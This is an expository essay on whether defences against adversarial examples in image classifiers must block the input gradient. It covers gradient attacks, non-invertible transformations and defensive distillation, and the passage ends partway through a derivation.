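# Must a defence against adversarial examples block the gradient? The argument and the evidence

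## Adversarial examples and the gradients used to find them

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label. An attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence.

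The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a label they had chosen, and found a very small one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They altered a series of photographs so that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled all of them "ostrich", though the photographs looked unchanged to the eye. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half the answers correct, while tailored changes roughly a sixteenth of that size made every answer wrong.

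Adversarial examples are therefore hard to find by chance, but easy to find for someone who knows which direction to change the input in. Most attacks get this direction from a gradient, and the argument over defences is largely about whether to block the attacker's access to that gradient.

### Budgets, goals and knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual way to define a "slightly" changed input. Let x be the original input, x′ the changed input and D a measure of distance. Then x′ is a valid adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. The number ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make.

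Most papers measure the attacker's change to an image with one of two distances, and a limit ε on that change is meaningful only if the distance is stated. The maximum-change distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. The Euclidean distance, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the attacker can spread it over many pixels or concentrate it in a few. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each and turning one pixel from black to white both give a Euclidean distance of 1.0, but the maximum change is 0.1 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

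Using either distance means assuming that a small enough change does not change the true label. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no such limit, but defend the convention because it makes claims precise enough to refute. They add that a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions too.

Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. They normally can't compute the worst case exactly, because that would mean searching every permitted change to every image. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack could lower it by an unknown amount.

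An attacker may also aim for any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or for a particular one (a targeted attack). Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that targeted attacks are strictly harder, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defender to make.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and the defence, but not the outcome of any random draw that the defence makes afresh for each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has only a similar model. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on a similar model and uses them on the target. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and uses its outputs to search by trial. In an adaptive attack, the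 attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

Carlini and colleagues insist on evaluating defences in the white-box setting, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when the adversary knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, since a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, but a model that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

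### Weight gradient and input gradient

A neural network is a chain of functions, called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a network with two layers, the first turns the image x into intermediate values h = f₁(x; θ₁), and the second turns those into one score per class, z = f₂(h; θ₂). The scores z are called logits, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network converts the logits into probabilities, and a loss function L measures how badly these fit the correct label y. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

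The chain rule of calculus gives the derivative of such a composition as a product, with one factor for each link:

∂L/∂θ₁ = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂h · ∂h/∂θ₁

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z · ∂z/∂h · ∂h/∂x

The upper line is a weight gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the first layer's weights changed and the image stayed the same. The lower line is the input gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the pixels changed and the weights stayed the same. The two products differ only in their final factor. The contrast is easier to see in a linear model with score w·x, where the derivative of the score with respect to a weight is the pixel it multiplies, and the derivative with respect to a pixel is its weight.

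Backpropagation, the standard way to compute these products, starts at the loss and works back towards the input. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that multiplying forwards takes time proportional to the number of inputs, while multiplying backwards takes time proportional to the number of outputs. A loss is a single number, so one backward pass can give its derivative with respect to every weight in the network and every pixel in the input.

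Training uses the weight gradient. It holds the images fixed and repeatedly moves the weights a little way against the gradient, so that the loss falls. An attacker turns the procedure round. In the notation of Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, training solves

minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

while the attacker keeps θ as training left it and solves

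maximise over δ, with δ within the budget: loss(θ, x + δ, y).

In practice, the gradient used to attack a classifier is computed in almost the same way as the gradient used to train one. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, uses the same backward call to attack a digit classifier as is used in training. One extra line tells the library to keep the derivative for the image.

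The gradient with respect to the pixels and the gradient with respect to the weights differ only in their last factor, so a defence can make the first useless while leaving the second intact. A preprocessor, a function that alters the image before the classifier receives it, can do this.

### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(θ, x, y). For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately L + g·δ, where g·δ is the sum over all pixels of the gradient at that pixel times the change to it. Under a maximum-change budget, the attacker can choose each pixel's change separately, anywhere between −ε and +ε. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign. That gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

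x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker then clips any pixel that has left the valid range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes using the sign as a choice supported by experience and says that using the gradient's actual values also works. The sum above gives a firmer reason to use the sign under a maximum-change budget. Under a Euclidean budget, the same reasoning gives the step ε·g/‖g‖₂, which is the gradient scaled to length ε.

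The method requires one forward pass and one backward pass. In its best-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a step of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record. The accuracy of Inkawhich's digit classifier falls as the budget grows, from 98.7% without an attack to 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2 and 16.5% at 0.3. People can still read the digits at ε = 0.3, although the changes are by then easy to see.

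### An example with 100 pixels

A simple example shows how small changes to many pixels add up. Take an image of 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1 that is a multiple of 0.05. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results to get a score. The label is correct if the score is positive and wrong if it is negative. The image scores 0.5. For example, fifty pixels at 0.55 with weights of +0.1 and fifty at 0.45 with weights of −0.1 give a score of 0.1 × (27.5 − 22.5) = 0.5. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1.

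The gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss has the opposite signs. The fast gradient sign method therefore subtracts 0.1 from every pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A hundred changes lower it by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the label flips. In the image just described, this swaps the values of the two groups of pixels.

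No other change within the budget could push the score lower, and any budget above 0.05 would have been enough to flip the label. If a coin toss instead decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.1, the expected change in the score would be zero. At least 75 of the 100 tosses would have to lower the score for it to reach even 0, and the probability of that is less than one in a million.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with n pixels and weights of average size m, a signed step with a budget of ε per pixel moves a linear score by ε·m·n. For a fixed budget, the effect therefore grows with the number of pixels. With 10,000 pixels and weights of average size 0.1, a budget just over 0.0005 is enough to flip the sign of a score of 0.5, and that is well below one brightness level of an 8-bit image. They also tested the method on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s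 from 7s with 1.6% error. At a budget of 0.25, the error rose to 99%.

They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because their layers behave in largely linear ways. This claim has less support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its fast-gradient counterpart lay in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The 100-pixel model therefore shows fairly well how small changes accumulate, but it is a poor guide to the shape of a deep network's loss a full perturbation budget away from the image.

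### Projected gradient descent and targeted attacks

Where the loss is curved, a gradient measured at the original image may be inaccurate by the end of one long step. An attacker can instead take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) did this by changing each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 at a time, and clipping the result after every step so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than ε. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, this iterative method made better adversarial images than the single step at every ε below 48 levels. Its changes were also finer, whereas a single step with a large ε ruins the picture for human viewers as well.

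Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the procedure as an instance of a standard optimisation method, projected gradient descent:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here t counts the steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point within the budget. For the maximum-change distance, the projection clips each pixel separately. The attacker climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to minus the loss. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker may run it many times and keep the best result. In the 100-pixel example, starting from the image itself with a step size of 0.05, the score goes from 0.5 to 0 to −0.5. Every later step would take the image outside the budget, so the projection moves it back.

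Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in different places but at very similar values of the loss. They conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would do much better, though they did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss that gradients fail to reach. They used the attack both to test models and to make the examples for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it during training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack.

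A targeted attack needs two alterations. The attacker puts the chosen wrong label in place of the correct one, and moves down the loss where the untargeted attack moves up:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y_target)) )

Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, and got errors as large as labelling a dog as an aeroplane. With only two labels, as in the 100-pixel example, targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent.

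All of these formulas contain the term ∇ₓL. If this term is zero, the steps leave the image unchanged, whatever the budget. Athalye and colleagues state that optimisation-based attacks require useful gradients from backpropagation. Blocking the gradient means designing a defence so that an attacker cannot obtain a useful input gradient. Masking means any state, intended or not, in which adversarial examples exist but the input gradient is useless for attack. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how a defence is built.

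If the attack needs this gradient, should a defence take it away?

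## The argument for blocking the gradient

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) argued in *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks* that a defence should block the gradient. Defenders at the time either trained networks on adversarial examples or made the networks more complicated, and both approaches left a gradient that an attacker could follow. The team proposed to stop the gradient from reaching the input, using a method that would work even if the whole design were public. They set out the idea in October and published a second, more ambitious version in December.

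### Why the existing defences seemed inadequate

The October argument starts with adversarial training. Wang and colleagues regarded it as a form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its images. They reasoned that the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite, so it may contain infinitely many adversarial examples, and no training set can cover them all. Whenever an attacker finds a new one, the defender has to train again. They also pointed out that adversarial training depends on quick methods of making adversarial examples, which attackers can use too.

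To show the problem, they trained two digit classifiers, A and B, on MNIST, and then trained a hardened version of each on fast-gradient examples. Hardened A misclassified 2.1% of ordinary test digits. Its error rate was 25.1% on fast-gradient examples made against plain A, 16.3% on those made against plain B, and 78.1% on examples made against hardened A itself.

This shows only that a network trained against a single-step attack can still fall to the same attack once the attacker recomputes it on the new weights, which is a narrower conclusion than the one they drew. The many-step adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not appear until the following year. The argument that there are infinitely many adversarial examples is weaker still, because there are also infinitely many possible handwritten digits, and a network learns to read them from a finite sample. Whether it can learn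 to handle adversarial inputs in the same way has to be tested by experiment.

Their case against the other defences is stronger. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on a first network's class probabilities, still yields an ordinary network with a gradient from output to input. Other researchers had put an autoencoder, a network trained to clean up its input, in front of the classifier. Anyone who knows about the autoencoder can treat the two networks as one and backpropagate through both. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks on this combined network needed smaller changes than attacks on the classifier alone.

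Blocking the gradient looked attractive because an attacker can still compute the gradient through a defence made of differentiable layers, such as the autoencoder. The attacker just has to multiply a few more derivatives.

### Removing one factor from the chain

The proposal assumes that attackers use the gradient. Wang and colleagues described attackers as differentiating the loss, which they called the cost function, to find out how to change the input. One reason they gave is that the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input affects the loss most, which they called "the most effective way of compromising the optimization of the cost function". The other is that the gradient is convenient to obtain, because backpropagation computes it the same way as in training. They thought that even an attacker who can't see the model would use a derivative, by training a similar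 model and differentiating that.

These are good reasons for an attacker to prefer the gradient, but they do not show that an attacker needs it. In December the team conceded that adversarial examples could be made in other ways.

The defence places a transformation g in front of the network f, so that the classifier computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the input gradient then has three factors:

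∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂f · ∂f/∂g · ∂g/∂x

Backpropagation through the network still gives the first two. Training doesn't need the derivative of g, because the transformation comes before all the weights that training adjusts. The attacker does need it, so the defender tries to choose a g whose derivative nobody can obtain.

An attacker can try to get round the blocked gradient by backpropagating only as far as the transformed data z = g(x), changing z to some z′ that the network misclassifies, and then looking for an image x′ with g(x′) = z′. The transformation must therefore also be hard to invert. Wang and colleagues called a transformation non-invertible if inverting it either takes too much computation to be practical or gives back a badly distorted input.

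A transfer attack needs neither the missing factor nor the inverse, so the team made resistance to transferred examples a separate goal. They expected to achieve it by reducing the number of dimensions in the data, which might filter out small changes before they reached the network.

### The transformations of October 2016

Principal component analysis (PCA), the obvious starting point, finds the directions along which a set of images varies most and describes each image by its coordinates along them. For MNIST, 100 coordinates keep over 90% of the variance in the original 784 pixels. But PCA is easy to undo: multiplying the coordinates by the transpose of the PCA matrix restores the image with little distortion. When Wang and colleagues altered the coordinates adversarially and rebuilt the images, an ordinary classifier misclassified 66.0% of them.

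They therefore modified PCA into what they called a designed linear mapping. For a single image x it computes

y = Cx + ω

where ω is random noise from a normal distribution. Some rows of the matrix C come from PCA and keep the useful information. The others are strongly correlated with one another, which makes the mapping harder to undo. The team cited a theorem that puts a floor under the error of any reconstruction x̂:

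‖x − x̂‖² ≥ κ₀ · σ² · s · log(p/s) / p_c

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, p the number of pixels, p_c the number of coordinates kept, s a measure of how sparse the images are, and κ₀ a constant that depends on the data. More noise raises the lower bound on the error, and keeping more coordinates reduces it. The correlated rows raise the upper bound, which makes bad reconstructions possible but doesn't guarantee them. The team tried inverting the mapping and reported high errors at every setting.

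Their other transformation, DrLIM (dimensionality reduction by learning an invariant mapping), is itself a convolutional network, the usual kind of network for images, and is trained on pairs of images. If D is the distance between the two outputs, the loss is ½D² when the images have the same label and ½·max(0, m − D)² when they don't. Training therefore pulls the outputs of same-label pairs together and pushes those of other pairs at least a margin m apart. An adversarial image that still resembles its original should then land among neighbours with the correct label.

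Wang and colleagues tested both transformations on fast-gradient examples made against an ordinary network, which misclassified 89.8% of them. An adversarially trained network misclassified 25.1%. The linear mapping, at its best setting, misclassified 26.1%, but it also misclassified 4.3% of unaltered digits. DrLIM's error was 13.8% on adversarial examples and 3.8% on unaltered digits, but the team trained and tested it on only five of the ten digits, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

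Neither transformation blocks the gradient. For the linear mapping, ∂y/∂x is C, which a white-box attacker knows by definition. The noise changes the point at which the attacker evaluates the other two factors but doesn't change ∂y/∂x. DrLIM is a neural network, so the attacker can backpropagate through it.

The argument wrongly assumed that a transformation nobody can invert must also block the gradient. Addition is a counterexample. A total of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4, yet the derivative of the total with respect to each number is 1. A white-box attacker could have run ordinary projected gradient descent on either design, but the team's experiments used examples made on other models.

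### The second design and its three requirements

In the December paper, the team made blocking the gradient a requirement of its own, alongside two others.

The transformation must first stop the gradient from passing between the network's output and the original input. The team held that every existing attack would then be guaranteed to fail, because they had described all of them as using that gradient.

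Inverting the transformation must also be computationally intractable. Otherwise, as they had explained in October, the attacker can still obtain a gradient at g(x) and work back from there to an input.

Finally, the transformation must keep the information that the classifier needs. Without this condition the task would be trivial, because turning every picture into the same grey square would block the gradient and resist inversion, even though it would make classification impossible.

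The team accused earlier defenders of "security through obscurity". They argued that adversarial training and distillation protect a network only while the attacker makes examples against a different model. An attacker who knows the defence can make examples against the defended network, and the protection largely disappears. The team said this criticism did not apply to their own defence, which keeps nothing secret. They argued that even an attacker who knows the transformation, the network and every weight cannot compute the derivative, and cannot find the inverse in a reasonable time.

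This reply is fair in principle, and it satisfies Kerckhoffs' principle. But it makes the defence depend entirely on the two claims of impossibility.

### Locally linear embedding and the two proofs

For the transformation, the team chose locally linear embedding (LLE), an existing method for describing data with fewer numbers. It works on a whole collection of images at once, in two steps. It first expresses each image as a weighted sum of its nearest neighbours, choosing the weights wᵢⱼ that

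minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ‖²

It then keeps those weights and looks for a shorter vector yᵢ for each image, so as to

minimise Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ‖²

with the vectors centred and scaled to rule out the trivial answer of all zeros. Images that were neighbours stay neighbours, and the classifier learns from the short vectors.

The proof that LLE blocks the gradient relies on LLE being non-parametric, which means that no fixed formula with stored parameters maps xᵢ to yᵢ. LLE computes yᵢ from the whole collection, so backpropagation has no layers to pass through. The team also considered computing the derivative from its definition, as the limit of ever smaller changes, but argued that this limit does not exist because the inputs are discrete points.

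That answer would also rule out an input gradient for an ordinary network, which has one even though its pixels are just as discrete. The solution of a minimisation problem can have a derivative too. A small change to an image generally moves its LLE vector smoothly, as long as the image keeps the same neighbours and the equations have a well-separated solution.

The proof therefore shows that standard backpropagation does not supply the derivative, but it does not rule out that an attacker could get or approximate the derivative another way. A working classifier has to find a vector for each new image, and an attacker who knows the design can run the same procedure on slightly different images and compare the results.

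The second proof concerns inversion, which means recovering the images from their short vectors. The team showed that this task can be written as a quadratic minimisation with a non-convex constraint. Problems of this type are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

But a class of problems can be NP-hard and still contain many easy members. The second step of LLE, for example, is a quadratic minimisation with a non-convex constraint, and a routine eigenvector calculation solves it. The attacker also already has the original image and needs only a nearby one that the classifier gets wrong, so they don't have to recover an image exactly.

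### The December experiments

The team tested the LLE design on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and on Windows audit logs from malicious and harmless programs. Each log is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that records which events occurred while the program ran. Attacks on the logs had to leave the malware working, so the team let them add up to ten events per program but not remove any.

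For the images, the team used the fast gradient sign method and a slower optimisation attack based on Euclidean distance. For the malware, they used an optimisation attack that counts changed features. The table gives the percentage of inputs that each model classified correctly.

| Test | Undefended | Adversarial training | Distillation | LLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST**, no attack | 98.5 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
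| Optimisation, made on undefended network | 6.9 | 94.6 | 96.2 | 95.3 |
| Fast gradient, made on undefended network | 6.4 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 96.0 |
| Optimisation, made on the defended model | – | 4.4 | 12.6 | not tested |
| Fast gradient, made on the defended model | – | 33.9 | 34.4 | not tested |
| **CIFAR-10**, no attack | 81.1 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 72.1 |
| Optimisation, made on undefended network | 33.8 | 69.5 | 57.0 | 63.3 |
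| Fast gradient, made on undefended network | 28.7 | 69.1 | 57.0 | 61.6 |
| Optimisation, made on the defended model | – | 32.8 | 35.7 | not tested |
| Fast gradient, made on the defended model | – | 50.5 | 45.6 | not tested |
| **Malware**, no attack | 94.0 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| Optimisation, made on undefended network | 30 | 92.8 | 29.5 | 91.1 |
| Optimisation, made on the defended model | – | 26.1 | 7.2 | not tested |

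The LLE design did well against transferred examples on MNIST and nearly matched adversarial training against them on malware. It did worse than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where it also lost nine percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed images.

More importantly, the team ran no white-box attack on their own model, because they thought the proofs already guaranteed its resistance. They therefore have no experimental support for their main claim, that the design withstands an attacker who knows everything about it. The results they did report provide little evidence about blocking the gradient, because they come from transfer attacks, which never need the target's gradient. These results measure how well LLE filters out changes aimed at a different network.

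These tests are mild even as transfer tests, because all the examples were made against an undefended network. In the earlier October experiments, hardened A misread 16.3% of the examples made against plain B, but 57.2% of those made against hardened B, a separate network with the same defence. The team had objected to distillation because an attacker could train a copy of the defended system and attack the copy, but they did not try this attack on the LLE design.

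They also left out query attacks and did not try replacing the transformation with a smooth substitute in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 and named it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

### From one design to a general rule

Katzir and Elovici (2018) stated the most general form of this position in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, where they called obfuscating the gradient a mandatory but not sufficient requirement for any defence or detector. They wrote that "any defense mechanism that allows direct gradient calculation can be easily overcome." Their reasoning is similar to the autoencoder case, in that an attacker can join a differentiable detector to the classifier and search for an input that fools both. Earlier work had broken detectors in this way.

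The researchers who argued for blocking the gradient had reason to be suspicious of differentiable defences, because earlier defences had been broken. But those failures don't prove that every differentiable defence must fail. The researchers' own detector is also weak evidence that blocking helps.

The detector is based on the idea that a network's early layers still represent an adversarial picture of a cat as a cat, while its late layers represent it as something else. For each layer, Katzir and Elovici built a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by the five most similar stored examples. They measured how unusual the sequence of labels was from layer to layer. They chose nearest neighbours partly because the method is not differentiable, which would stop simple gradient attacks on the detector.

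The detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10, or 0.95 on CIFAR-10 excluding images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. The attack, a strong optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner, aimed only to fool the classifier, so the experiment did not test whether the missing gradient stops an attacker from evading the detector.

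The requirements of 2016 stayed in use longer than the designs they came with. *FenceBox* (2020), a collection of image transformations for defence, still describes a suitable transformation as one that is commonly both non-differentiable and non-invertible. It also concedes that attackers who approximate the gradient defeat the simple versions. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) responds to the same difficulty with stricter requirements.

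Recent work tends to make more modest claims. In *MOAT*, Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) defend image classifiers that save computation by discarding unimportant parts of a picture. The attack does not change the label but makes the network keep parts it would normally discard. Their defence resizes the image by a random factor, smooths it and compresses it as a JPEG file. They argue that the random resizing leaves the attacker uncertain and that the compression, which is not differentiable, makes gradient attacks "more difficult".

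Without the defence, the attack cancelled 60.6% of the computational savings on one model. With the defence, it cancelled 7.5%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.5% to 76.5%. Goyal and colleagues write of making attacks more difficult, whereas the 2016 team wrote of guarantees.

*DRIFT* (2025) also aims to deny the attacker a useful gradient, but it explicitly rejects masking. It passes the image through several filters that remain differentiable, and trains them to have gradients that point in different directions, so that an attacker who combines them finds no consistent direction to follow.

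### Three premises

The case for blocking the gradient depends on three premises:

1. Practical attackers must differentiate the loss with respect to the input.
2. A publicly known design can stop them from computing or approximating that derivative.
3. Without the derivative, finding adversarial inputs costs too much.

If all three hold, a network can be safe to use even though adversarial examples surround every image it classifies, because finding them is impractical for anyone. This is the most attractive feature of the position, since the defender doesn't have to correct the network's behaviour over a space too large to search.

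The first and third premises are easy to confuse. An attack that works without any derivative refutes the first, but the third still holds if that attack takes millions of attempts for each image. The second premise must cover approximating the gradient as well as calculating it exactly, because an attacker needs only a direction that raises the loss, and a rough one may be enough.

The 100-pixel example gives the third premise some intuitive support, because random changes had almost no chance of doing what one gradient step did. But random guessing is the least efficient substitute for a gradient, and an attacker who learns from each attempt could do far better.

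## The argument that blocking targeted attacks would stop a network learning

In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) argued that a trainable network cannot block the gradient that targeted attacks use. A year earlier, they had called gradient obfuscation mandatory for any defence. If both claims were right, nobody could defend a trainable network. They reached the later claim by studying defensive distillation, which shrinks the gradient until a computer rounds it to zero.

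### How defensive distillation works

The last step of most classifiers, called softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used a version with an adjustable temperature T:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

An ordinary softmax has T = 1. With logits of 2 and 0, the leading class gets a probability of 88% at T = 1 and 52% at T = 20. The temperature changes the confidence but not the order of the classes.

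The defender trains two networks of the same design:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record the probabilities it gives to every class.
3. Train the second network at the same temperature, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues expected the recorded probabilities to carry more information than plain labels. A badly written 7 might be recorded as 60% a 7 and 40% a 1, and a network that learns from these probabilities should fit its training images less tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, the derivative of each probability with respect to a pixel shrinks as the temperature T rises. They thought the weights would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said this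 needed further formal analysis.

They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted method that uses derivatives to pick a few pixels and changes those a lot. For each of 100 images from each dataset, they tried to make the network output each of the nine wrong labels while changing at most 112 input values. At a temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried.

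Distillation at T = 100 made the gradients almost disappear, raising the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908 out of 10,000. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. They wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because they could not see how knowing about it would help an attacker.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with the untargeted fast gradient sign method. At ε = 0.3, the attack's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

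### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

The argument that a high temperature reduces sensitivity assumes the logits stay fixed, but training changes them. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained with its logits divided by T learns to make them about T times larger. On MNIST, they found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the defender stops dividing by T, the softmax receives these large logits at full size and gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1.

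Carlini and Wagner used their knowledge of the defence to adapt the attack, dividing the logits by T again while computing it. With this change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, JSMA reached its target for 96.4% of images on the distilled network and changed about 36 pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

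A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published the stronger method now known by their names. It looks for a change δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping every pixel in its valid range. For a target label t, the function f is

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z(x′) are the logits. With κ = 0, f falls to zero when the target's logit catches up with the highest of the others. A larger κ demands a more confident mistake. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong answer, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that works.

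The attack uses the logits directly, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), which applies the idea to image captions, explains that the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which vanishes as P nears 0 or 1. It contrasts this with a loss on the logits, whose derivative stays at −1 until the target has the highest logit.

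Carlini and Wagner build a version of their attack for each of three distances. The Euclidean version uses the formula unchanged. To change as few pixels as possible, they run the Euclidean attack repeatedly and each time freeze a pixel that contributes little. For the maximum-change distance, they penalise every pixel change above a threshold and lower the threshold step by step.

All three versions succeeded on every image tested, with or without distillation. The table gives the average size of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong label.

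| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Maximum change | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the Euclidean and maximum changes nearly doubled, although they remained very small. But on MNIST, raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 100 did not increase the Euclidean distance (the correlation was −0.05), even though JSMA failed more often as the temperature rose.

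Members of the original team later revised the defence. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes the revision as a response to numerical instability. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) reports that the revision made masking less likely.

### A simpler attack that also worked

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that a much simpler attack than Carlini and Wagner's also worked against distilled networks, though many researchers had credited Carlini and Wagner's success to the sophistication of their method. They distilled networks at T = 50 and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. On two of their three datasets, the gradients were usually so small that the computer stored them as zero, so the attack left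 those images unchanged. When they switched to the targeted form of the same one-step attack, the gradients were no longer lost, and the distilled networks were as vulnerable as the others.

Katzir and Elovici set out to explain this difference. They reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits, so they could plot both logits in two dimensions, and distilled a network at T = 30. Its logits were about 15 times larger than those of an ordinary network. The untargeted fast gradient sign method failed on most images, as did its many-step version and JSMA. The targeted sign methods and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded. The contrast surprised them, because with only two labels, moving away from one means moving towards the other.

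Their explanation starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit. At T = 1, for a loss computed with label y,

L = −log P_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the last term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is Pᵢ. The term −z_y contributes −1 if i is the label y and nothing otherwise. Hence

∂L/∂zᵢ = Pᵢ − yᵢ

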